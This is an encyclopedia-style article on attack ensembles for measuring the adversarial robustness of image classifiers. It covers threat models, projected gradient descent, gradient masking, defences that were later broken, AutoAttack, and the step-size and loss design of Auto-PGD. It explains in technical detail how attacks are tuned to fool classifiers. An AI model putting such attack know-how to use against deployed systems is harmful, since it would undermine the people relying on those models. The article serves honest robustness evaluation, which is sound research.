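# Attack ensembles for evaluating adversarial robustness

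## Adversarial robustness and why one attack overstates it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could switch the label. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers measure robustness by running an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples near each test input, and counting the inputs for which it finds none. A weak attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a single attack tends to make a model look more robust than it is. An attack ensemble reduces this error by running several different attacks on the same inputs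 and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

### Threat models, distances and robust accuracy

An attacker with no limits can always change a classifier's label, for example by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know and what resources they can use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal. They argue that a threat model is needed to test the claim properly, because without one either no experiment can refute it or a trivial one does.

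For images, the usual threat model lets the attacker add any perturbation δ whose size stays within a perturbation budget, written ε. Size needs a distance, and the common ones belong to a family that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. Setting p = 1 gives the l1 distance, the sum of all the changes, and p = 2 gives l2, ordinary Euclidean distance. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel, and l0 is simply the number of pixels that differ. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare two ways of altering it:

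| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels shift by 0.03 | 784 | 23.52 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

An l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a faint shift of the whole image but not a single bright dot, while an l0 budget of ten pixels allows the dot but not the shift. A robustness figure therefore means little without its distance and budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common choice is an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. None of these distances matches human perception well, and real attackers need not respect them. Carlini and colleagues still defend their use, arguing that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks.

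With distance and budget fixed, the true robust accuracy of a classifier f on n test inputs is the share of inputs that no permitted perturbation can break:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\,[\,f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the classifier gives the correct label yᵢ and 0 when it does not. The minimum is hard to compute. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each of which can take up to 17 settings within the budget of 8, so the number of combinations can have nearly 3,800 digits. Evaluators can't check them all, so they use the result of a search in place of the minimum. The term *robust accuracy* obscures this difference because, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts, it came into use as the name for accuracy under one particular attack.

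### Projected gradient descent

That attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard. PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. It also needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. This is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

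Next the attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the input. Training a network uses gradients to adjust its weights. Here the weights stay as they are, and the gradient shows for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss. Every pixel moves one small step, of size α, in the harmful direction. Then comes the projection: a pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the edge of the budget, and a value below 0 or above 1 returns to the valid range. The cycle repeats for a set number of steps. In symbols, with Π for the projection,

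$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big)$$

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03, the step is 0.01 and the gradient keeps pointing upward. The pixel moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then stays there because the projection cancels every further step. Other pixels may still move, since their gradients can change sign as the image changes. The fast gradient sign method, an older and cruder attack, takes only a single step of size ε.

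Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence. In adversarial training, the network learns from new adversarial examples that the attack generates throughout training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) later tested a network from Mądry's group with almost the same clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 44.04% under AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks.

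### Other kinds of attack

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the model's gradients and so requires access to its weights. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which may be a probability for each class or just the winning label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the real target. Transfer attacks can be much weaker. Seven-step PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% with the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% when the examples came from a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. Carlini and colleagues want evaluations to assume a white-box attacker. Robustness to that attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not vice versa, and security engineers have long refused to rely on keeping a design secret.

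Plain PGD is also untargeted, so it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack needs a particular one. Although the targeted task is harder in theory, trying each wrong label in turn sometimes causes more inputs to be misclassified. This is because an untargeted attack typically lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, while a targeted attack raises its confidence in a chosen wrong class.

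Finally, PGD works within a fixed budget. A minimum-norm attack looks instead for the smallest change that causes an error. The l2 attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x+\delta)$$

where ℓ is a loss that stops falling once the model gives the target label. A binary search sets the constant c. If c is too small, the label does not change, and if it is too large, the perturbation grows bigger than it needs to be. The attack yields a distance for every input, and the evaluator can read robust accuracy at any budget from those distances by counting the inputs that lie beyond it. PGD needs a new run for each budget.

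### What a failed search proves

An adversarial example proves that a model is not robust on that input, and anyone can verify it by running the model on the altered image, checking the label and measuring the change. A failed search is inconclusive, because there may be no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, or the search may have missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which a defender has to show that no attack works but an attacker needs only one that does.

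Measured robust accuracy is therefore the true value plus the share of inputs for which an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. That share is never negative, so the measured value is an upper bound on the true one. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that this bound can be arbitrarily loose. Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound. For one network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a proof guarantees robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and Croce and Hein lowered the measured value to 93.96% by attacking it, so the true value is known to within 0.64 points. Few models have such a proof, because most proof methods need a network designed for them. Random testing does not help either, because a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once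 in a billion.

### How a search fails

Poorly chosen attack settings are the most common cause of overstated robustness. If its steps are too small or too few, PGD stops before it reaches an adversarial example, and badly chosen steps can make it circle around one. Mosbach and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained with "logit squeezing", which penalizes large logits (raw class scores). At a perturbation budget of 0.3, the network had 70.6% robust accuracy against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01. With 200 steps of about 0.2, its accuracy fell to 39.0%, and repeating that search from 10,000 random starting points lowered it to 5.0%. The same changes lowered an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

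Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images, found that it always ended at nearly the same loss, and conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This was reasonable for the networks they studied, but logit squeezing produces a jagged loss surface with many local peaks, so the loss PGD reaches depends on where it starts.

A second cause is the loss. Writing p for the model's probabilities, z for its logits and y for the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

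$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is nearly 1 and the other probabilities are nearly 0, so every coefficient in the formula is also nearly 0. Floating-point arithmetic then rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and the attack makes no progress. Multiplying all the logits by a thousand produces this effect without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack using the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, which made the network look almost invulnerable, but an attack using a targeted loss that ignores the scale of the logits reduced it to 41.16%.

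Vanishing gradients of this sort are a case of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gave an early account of it and used transfer attacks to get around it. Athalye and colleagues sort masking caused by a defence's design into three types. Gradients may be missing or wrong because the model contains a non-differentiable step, they may be random because the model is random, or they may vanish or explode in a very long computation. Rounding is the simplest example of the first type. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a network that stores its numbers at low precision can look resistant to PGD. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that examples computed on the full-precision version still fool such a network.

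Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shows how attack results can reveal gradient masking. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 80% on CIFAR-10 against its inventors' white-box attack, but only 67% against transfer attacks, which are black-box. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the higher accuracy under the white-box attack meant that attack was flawed. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when running the network forward but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training without the encoding.

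Attack code can also have bugs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had fooled the model.

### Broken defences and the 2019 guidelines

Between 2016 and 2019, these failures discredited a series of published defences. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples against it for every image they tried. Distillation had made the logits about a hundred times larger, and the older attacks had failed because their gradients rounded to zero. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) then defeated ten methods that try to detect adversarial examples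 rather than classify them correctly, using loss functions written for each detector. They warned that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers' attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, all within the threat models that the defences' inventors had chosen. The attacks did not break the other two, both forms of adversarial training. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several recent defences to near zero.

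In March, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) reported in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* 27.9% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, where the previous best was 1.5%. Within months, Logan Engstrom and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a model of this kind to 0.6%. Their test was a little unfair to the method, because they attacked a version trained on clean images alone, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining it with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues tested the combination and found that some gain remained, though far less than the original paper had claimed.

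Two of the inventors of logit pairing, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, were among the nine researchers who published evaluation guidelines in February 2019. Carlini and colleagues ask for a precise threat model, for an attacker who knows how the defence works, and above all for adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed against the particular defence under test. Running existing attacks with default settings does not suffice. Much of the rest is a set of checks on the attacks themselves:

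- An attack with many steps should break more inputs than a single step.
- A larger budget should break more inputs, and an unlimited one should break them all. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so a classifier that still beats guessing has exposed a faulty attack.
- White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, input by input as well as on average.
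- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference.
- The attacks should differ in kind and include at least one that needs no gradients and one that sees only the final label.

Researchers still use these checks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from outputs alone. PGD should be the stronger attack, and it is on every model but one, which the paper therefore flags for gradient masking. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. On the logit-squeezing network, SPSA left accuracy at 54.1%, so an evaluator who had already improved PGD enough to lower accuracy to 39.0% would have seen PGD beat SPSA as expected and had no warning that the true figure was 5.0% or lower.

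The guidelines describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and later work supports this. Pintor and colleagues counted 13 defences, all published after the guidelines, whose robustness figures were later found to be inflated. Croce and Hein found the same problem in papers that had tried to follow the advice. They attributed it to the lack of a test that works reliably without manual tuning for each new defence. They built AutoAttack to provide such a test, and it is now the standard tool of the public ranking RobustBench.

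## What an attack ensemble is and what it is not

AutoAttack runs four attacks on a model but reports a single robust accuracy. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, write the rule that combines the results, under which one success is enough, as a maximum. Let s_a(x) be 1 if attack a breaks input x, and 0 if it does not. An ensemble E then has the result

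$$s_E(x)=\max_{a\in E}\, s_a(x)$$

on that input, and its estimate of robust accuracy over n inputs is

$$R_E = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_E(x_i)$$

An input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as broken from the start. Each component attack starts from the original input, stays within the same perturbation budget, and does not use the other attacks' results.

### Combining results input by input

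An attack ensemble takes the worst result across attacks for each input, then averages over inputs. Reporting the lowest robust accuracy under any single attack instead ignores the fact that different attacks break different inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend the per-input version. It also avoids a common problem in which model 1 looks better under attack X and model 2 looks better under attack Y, leaving it unclear which is more robust. Averaging robust accuracy over the attacks is worse still, because adding a weak attack then makes the model look better. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists this averaging among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

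With the maximum, adding an attack can never raise the estimate. Every input that was already broken stays broken, and the new attack either breaks more or changes nothing. If R is the true robust accuracy, then

$$R \;\le\; R_{E\cup\{a\}} \;\le\; R_E$$

The left-hand inequality holds because each counted success is a real adversarial example. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out that stronger, undiscovered attacks may exist, so even a large ensemble's estimate may stay above R. Adding a useless attack to the ensemble wastes compute but does no other harm.

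Many attacks start from random points, so two runs of the same attack may break slightly different sets of inputs. A large ensemble could therefore do slightly worse than an earlier run of a smaller one. Liu and colleagues fix the random seeds to rule this out.

The guarantee also applies to each model separately. Adding an attack can change how models rank, since it may lower one model's robust accuracy far more than another's. Croce and Hein tested two CIFAR-10 networks with a version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss, and found robust accuracies of 71.40% and 61.74%. Under all four attacks of AutoAttack, the first network's robust accuracy fell to 36.45% and the second's to 59.53%.

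For minimum-norm attacks, which return a distance instead of a yes or no, the ensemble keeps the smallest distance that any component finds for each input. This is the same rule as for yes-or-no attacks, since some attack succeeds within a budget ε exactly when the smallest distance is at most ε. Running more attacks or queries can therefore never raise the robust accuracy estimate at any budget, which sometimes makes further queries unnecessary. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared an established network, attacked with 12,000 queries per input (forward and backward passes through the model), with a candidate attacked with only 4,000. The candidate's robust accuracy was already lower at every perturbation size, and another 8,000 queries could not have raised it, so the comparison did not need them.

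### Strength and complementarity

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on ten inputs, all of which the model classifies correctly when nobody attacks it.

| Attacks | Inputs broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 50% |
| B | 4 to 7 | 60% |
| C | 1 to 4 | 60% |
| A and B | 1 to 7 | 30% |
| A and C | 1 to 5 | 50% |
| B and C | 1 to 7 | 30% |
| A, B and C | 1 to 7 | 30% |

B and C are equally strong, since each breaks four inputs by itself. Adding B to A lowers the estimate from 50% to 30%, but adding C to A does not lower it, because A already breaks every input that C breaks. An attack's strength is the share of inputs it breaks alone. Its complementarity is the share it breaks that the rest of the ensemble misses, so it depends on which other attacks are in the ensemble. Adding C to B, for example, lowers the estimate from 60% to 30%. B and C together do as well as all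 three attacks, so the ensemble does not need A, even though A is the strongest single attack. Picking the attacks with the best individual scores can therefore produce a poor ensemble. An attack's contribution also tends to shrink as more attacks are added.

The combined score depends on which inputs each attack breaks, so it cannot be calculated from the individual scores alone. If A breaks five of the ten inputs and B breaks four, robust accuracy against both could be anywhere from 10%, if they break no inputs in common, to 50%, if A also breaks every input that B breaks.

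The sets of images that different attacks break overlap more on some networks than on others. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured 29.73% robust accuracy under a targeted version of PGD and 29.10% under FAB, a minimum-norm attack. The full ensemble of four attacks lowered it to 26.93%, which means that 217 of the 10,000 test images withstood the best single attack but not the ensemble. On a second network, the same two attacks left 38.50% and 38.97%, and the full ensemble also left 38.50%, so the other three attacks broke no image that the best one had missed. On both networks the two best attacks scored within a point of each other, so an evaluator could not have used those scores to predict which network's accuracy would drop more under the full ensemble.

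Carlini and colleagues say that the best single attack often comes very close to the per-input result. They also warn against adding nearly identical attacks to an evaluation. For example, the Basic Iterative Method is almost the same as PGD but lacks the random first step, so running both is less useful than running one of them and a more different attack.

### Running each attack only on the survivors

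Once an attack has broken an input, there is no point in attacking that input again. AutoAttack therefore runs its component attacks in sequence and gives each one only the inputs that survived the previous ones. In the example with ten inputs, running all three attacks on every input takes 30 runs. Passing on only the survivors takes 10 + 5 + 3 = 18 runs in the order A, B, C and 10 + 6 + 5 = 21 in the order C, A, B, and inputs 8, 9 and 10 survive in both cases.

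The order of the attacks thus changes how much compute the evaluation uses but not its result, provided that each attack does the same thing to an input regardless of what ran before and that every attack gets to finish. If the evaluator stops after a fixed amount of compute, the order can affect the result, because the last attacks may be cut short or never run.

It makes sense to run strong attacks that need few queries first and attacks that need many queries last. *Less Is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, reports query counts for one robust CIFAR-10 network. The first attack used an average of 196 queries per image, and the whole sequence used 6,683. About half of these came from the last attack, the black-box Square Attack, which can use up to 5,000 queries per image and ran only on the 67.8% of images that had survived the first three attacks.

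A robust model takes more queries to test because more inputs survive the attacks. Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack needed an average of 183 queries per input for a network with zero robust accuracy and 7,566 for one with 77.1%.

The log of such a sequence shows how many inputs each attack broke that earlier attacks had not, which is not a measure of the attack's strength. In the order A, B, C, the counts are five, two and zero. In the order C, B, A, they are four for C, three for B and zero for A, although A is the strongest of the three. To measure the strength of each attack, the evaluator has to run it on all the inputs, as Croce and Hein did for the scores above. The 2019 guidelines' check that white-box attacks beat black-box attacks input by input also requires running each attack on all the inputs.

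### Why every success must be checkable

Taking the maximum means that one success outweighs any number of failures, which is safe only if every reported success is real. For an image classifier, anyone can verify a success, but only if two assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the perturbation has not changed the correct label. Croce and colleagues use budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same for every permitted perturbation. The assumption fails with a much larger budget. Carlini and colleagues note that most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at an l-infinity budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255, and a "wrong" answer to an unrecognisable image is very little evidence of anything.

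The model must also give the same answer to the same input each time. If a randomised classifier mislabels an image one time in fifty, whatever anyone does to it, the chance of at least one error in a hundred attempts is about 87%, and taking the maximum over those attempts would count a random error as a successful attack. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers, partly because the definition of robust accuracy becomes unclear for them. When Croce and Hein evaluated some, they instead repeated the test five times and took, for each input, the attack that did best on average. The problem is harder with language models, because a fallible judge often decides whether an attack succeeded, and every additional attack gives the judge another chance to be wrong.

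### Procedures that resemble an ensemble

With **random restarts**, an evaluator runs one attack many times from different starting points and counts an input as broken if any run succeeds. An ensemble uses the same counting rule, so adding restarts, like adding attacks, can never raise the estimate of robust accuracy. But all the runs share one loss and one search method, so they share the same weaknesses. Restarts test whether an attack failed because of where it began, which was clearly the case for the logit-squeezing network. They do not help when the gradient of the loss rounds to zero throughout the budget.

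A single attack with many restarts can match an ensemble with enough computation. AutoAttack got below the published robust accuracy for all but one of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested. For that model, it reached 52.84%, compared with a published figure of 52.81% from a version of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or up to 36,000 steps per image. Restarts also combine well with ensembles, many of which give each component attack several restarts.

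In a chained attack, the second attack starts from the first one's output. This tests whether the first attack can move an image to a point from which the second succeeds. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, followed by the fast gradient sign method produced a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the same two attacks. Some of that gain may come from a wider threat model rather than a better search, because the chained image contains both kinds of change and each image in the ensemble contains only one.

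When all the attacks in a chain use the same distance, their changes accumulate and may exceed the budget, so they need to be corrected. Mao and colleagues clip or rescale them between attacks. A chain also lacks the ensemble's guarantee, because a later attack may undo an earlier success. Mao and colleagues restore the guarantee by keeping every intermediate image and counting a success at any stage.

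An attack can apply several types of perturbation to one input. A model that copes separately with a photograph being darker, tilted or off-colour may fail when all three changes occur together. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by changing the hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation of a single image and adding an l-infinity perturbation. For rotation, the attack follows the gradient with respect to the angle instead of the pixels. Each type has its own permitted range, but no common budget limits the total, so the result can lie outside what any one type permits.

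The order of the changes matters here, unlike in an ensemble. If a pixel has a value of 0.6, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.2 for contrast gives 0.96, while the reverse order gives 0.92. Hsiung and colleagues let their attack learn the order, which raised its success rate over random ordering by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

In work on transfer attacks, "ensemble" refers to a group of models. An attacker without access to the target might train three surrogate models, look for one perturbation that fools all three, and then try it on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend this over using a single surrogate because the examples transfer better. The perturbation should fool every surrogate, whereas in an attack ensemble one successful attack is enough. The procedure tests whether someone who cannot see inside the model could still break it. It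 yields one transfer attack, which an evaluator may include in an attack ensemble.

Finally, an evaluation over a union of threat models tests whether a model withstands an attacker who can choose between, for example, an l1, an l2 and an l-infinity budget. The model counts as robust on an input only if no attack succeeds within any of the three budgets, so the evaluation again takes the worst case for each input. However, adding a threat model permits more perturbations and can lower the true robust accuracy, whereas adding an attack within one threat model brings the estimate closer to a fixed true value.

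The difference can be large. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues had trained against l-infinity perturbations. The network kept 66.5% accuracy at the usual l-infinity budget and 64.2% at an l2 budget of 0.5, but only 9.1% at an l1 budget of 12. Its robust accuracy against the union of the three is therefore at most 9.1%. A network that Maini and colleagues had trained against all three kinds of perturbation kept 35.5% for l-infinity, 58.9% for l2 and 41.3% for l1, so its accuracy against the union is at most 35.5%. Calculating the exact accuracies against the union would require the results for each input, just as calculating the combined score of A and B does.

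Adding an attack from outside the stated threat model to an ensemble will often lower the measured robust accuracy without giving a better estimate of robustness under that threat model. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence claimed to be robust only to l2 changes of size 1.5 or less. They consider finding adversarial examples with an l-infinity size below 0.1 useful research, but say it does not break the defence because the claim does not cover such examples.

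## Parameter-free attacks: step sizes and loss functions that set themselves

Users of plain PGD must choose the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that users don't have to make these choices, and they call its component attacks parameter-free. These attacks still contain constants, but each constant has the same value for every model. The user chooses at most the compute budget, which for an attack like PGD is the number of iterations.

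### Why the evaluator's choices matter

The step size alone can decide which of two defences looks better. Croce and Hein attacked two CIFAR-10 networks, one by Zhang and Wang and one by Carmon and colleagues, using PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts. With a step size of ε/4, robust accuracy was 66.79% for Zhang and Wang's network and 61.86% for Carmon and colleagues'. With a step size of 2ε, the ranking reversed, with accuracies of 57.31% and 63.15% respectively. Under AutoAttack, they were 36.64% and 59.53%.

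Researchers usually evaluate their own defences, so they could have reported the higher figure in good faith by keeping a default setting. A large step can also overstate robustness. On a defence by Pang and colleagues that combines three networks, robust accuracy under PGD was 17.23% with a step of 2ε but only 5.96% with a step of ε/4.

Mosbach and colleagues instead recommend searching exhaustively over step sizes and numbers of steps, then adding many restarts. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing, robust accuracy was 27.0% against ten steps from one starting point and 1.7% against 400 larger steps from each of 100 starting points. But the stronger attack takes 40,000 steps per image, on top of the search for good settings, and someone still has to decide which settings to search. A parameter-free attack may miss the best setting for a particular model, but two teams that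 use it with the same budget run the same attack, so their results are comparable.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) credits AutoAttack's status as the standard test partly to its "deterministic, parameter-free design". AutoAttack is not strictly deterministic, since restarts begin at random points and one of its four attacks uses random search.

### Auto-PGD

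Like PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD) repeatedly takes a step along the gradient followed by a projection, but it adjusts the step size as it runs. Croce and Hein had found that with a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising no matter how many iterations remain. Extremely small steps avoided this plateau but gave no better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of a PGD attack's strength.

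APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel. If a pixel's original value is 0.50 and ε is 0.03, it can take any value from 0.47 to 0.53, and one step of 0.06 can move it from one end of that range to the other.

After the first step, APGD adds momentum, which means that each move keeps part of the previous one. With η for the current step size and Π for the projection, the update is

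$$z^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k},y))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^{k})+0.25\,(x^{k}-x^{k-1})\big)$$

Here z is the point that plain PGD would move to. Suppose a pixel has just risen from 0.49 to 0.51, the step is now 0.02 and the gradient points down. Plain PGD would return the pixel to 0.49, and if the gradient kept changing sign, the pixel would alternate between the two values indefinitely. APGD moves it down by 0.75 × 0.02 and up by 0.25 × 0.02, so it lands at 0.50.

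APGD uses the sign of the gradient for the l-infinity distance and divides the gradient by its length for l2. An l1 version changes only the pixel values with the largest gradients. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this version to generate training examples.

At certain iterations, called checkpoints, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
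- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The second condition detects cycles. If the loss repeatedly goes from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and back to 1.0, three in four steps raise it, so the step size passes the 75% test even though the loss never exceeds 1.3.

Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because smaller steps make the search more local and the best point found is the sensible place to search around. APGD also outputs the best point of the whole run rather than the last, which avoids the fault that Pintor and colleagues found in four attack libraries.

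The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the run. Checkpoint j comes at iteration ⌈p_j N⌉, where N is the total number of iterations, the brackets mean rounding up, and p_j is the sum of the first j interval lengths d, each a fraction of the run:

$$d_1=0.22,\qquad d_{i+1}=\max(d_i-0.03,\ 0.06),\qquad p_j=d_1+\dots+d_j$$

When APGD runs for 100 iterations, the first interval lasts 22 iterations and each later one is three shorter, down to a minimum of six. The checkpoints therefore fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size keeps its initial value at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raised the loss. If APGD halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64 by iteration 93. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8/255, this is a drop from 16 colour levels to an eighth of a level.

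This schedule gives the attack a long period of exploration with large steps, then shorter and shorter periods of refinement. The checkpoints are fractions of the iteration budget, so exploration lengthens with the budget, and a run of 1,000 iterations keeps its first step size until iteration 220. Croce and Hein found that longer runs raise the loss more slowly but end at a higher value. Adding 100 iterations to a finished run of 100 is therefore not equivalent to a run of 200, and an evaluator who wants to check that doubling the iterations makes no difference has to start again.

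### Why cross-entropy fails when logits are large

A good step size does not help if the cross-entropy gradient has rounded to zero, as it does when the model is almost certain of the correct class. If four classes have logits 10, 4, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the model gives that class a probability of 0.9974, and the weight on its logit in the gradient is −0.0026. This small weight is harmless because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

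Multiplying all the logits by 100 reduces the runner-up's probability to about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁶¹. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. Every weight in the gradient then becomes zero, and PGD stops moving.

This happens in the network by Atzmon and colleagues from section 1, which looked almost invulnerable to cross-entropy attacks, with 79.67% robust accuracy. To test the explanation, Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images for each divisor. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and PGD achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack, with the same loss, much more effective.

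*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later measured the effect. The network's robust accuracy under a PGD attack was 79.12% with plain cross-entropy and 40.15% when the attack first rescaled the logits separately for each input, so arithmetic error accounted for about 39 points of the apparent robustness. The paper also shows that rounding can distort a gradient before it reaches zero, and that the risk is greater at lower precision. The maximum rounding error in its analysis is 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit numbers, which is about 8,000 times as large.

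### The Carlini-Wagner and DLR losses

An attack can avoid probabilities altogether and use the logits. The best-known loss of this kind is the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which in its untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=-z_y+\max_{i\ne y} z_i$$

The CW loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. In the example, it equals 4 − 10 = −6. Croce and Hein object that it still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

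They therefore proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the same quantity by another difference of logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The symbols π₁ and π₃ stand for the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference, and multiplying every logit by a constant changes both in proportion, so the ratio stays the same. It lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when the model is wrong. In the example it is −(10 − 4)/(10 − 1), or about −0.67, at either scale:

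| Quantity | Logits 10, 4, 1, 0 | Logits 1000, 400, 100, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.0026 | 0 |
| Weight on the correct logit in its gradient | −0.0026 | 0 |
| CW loss | −6 | −600 |
| DLR loss | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The rescaling makes the gradient of the CW loss 100 times larger but doesn't change its direction. PGD discards the gradient's size, so the attack takes the same steps as before. Only a rescaling extreme enough to exceed floating-point range would stop the attack.

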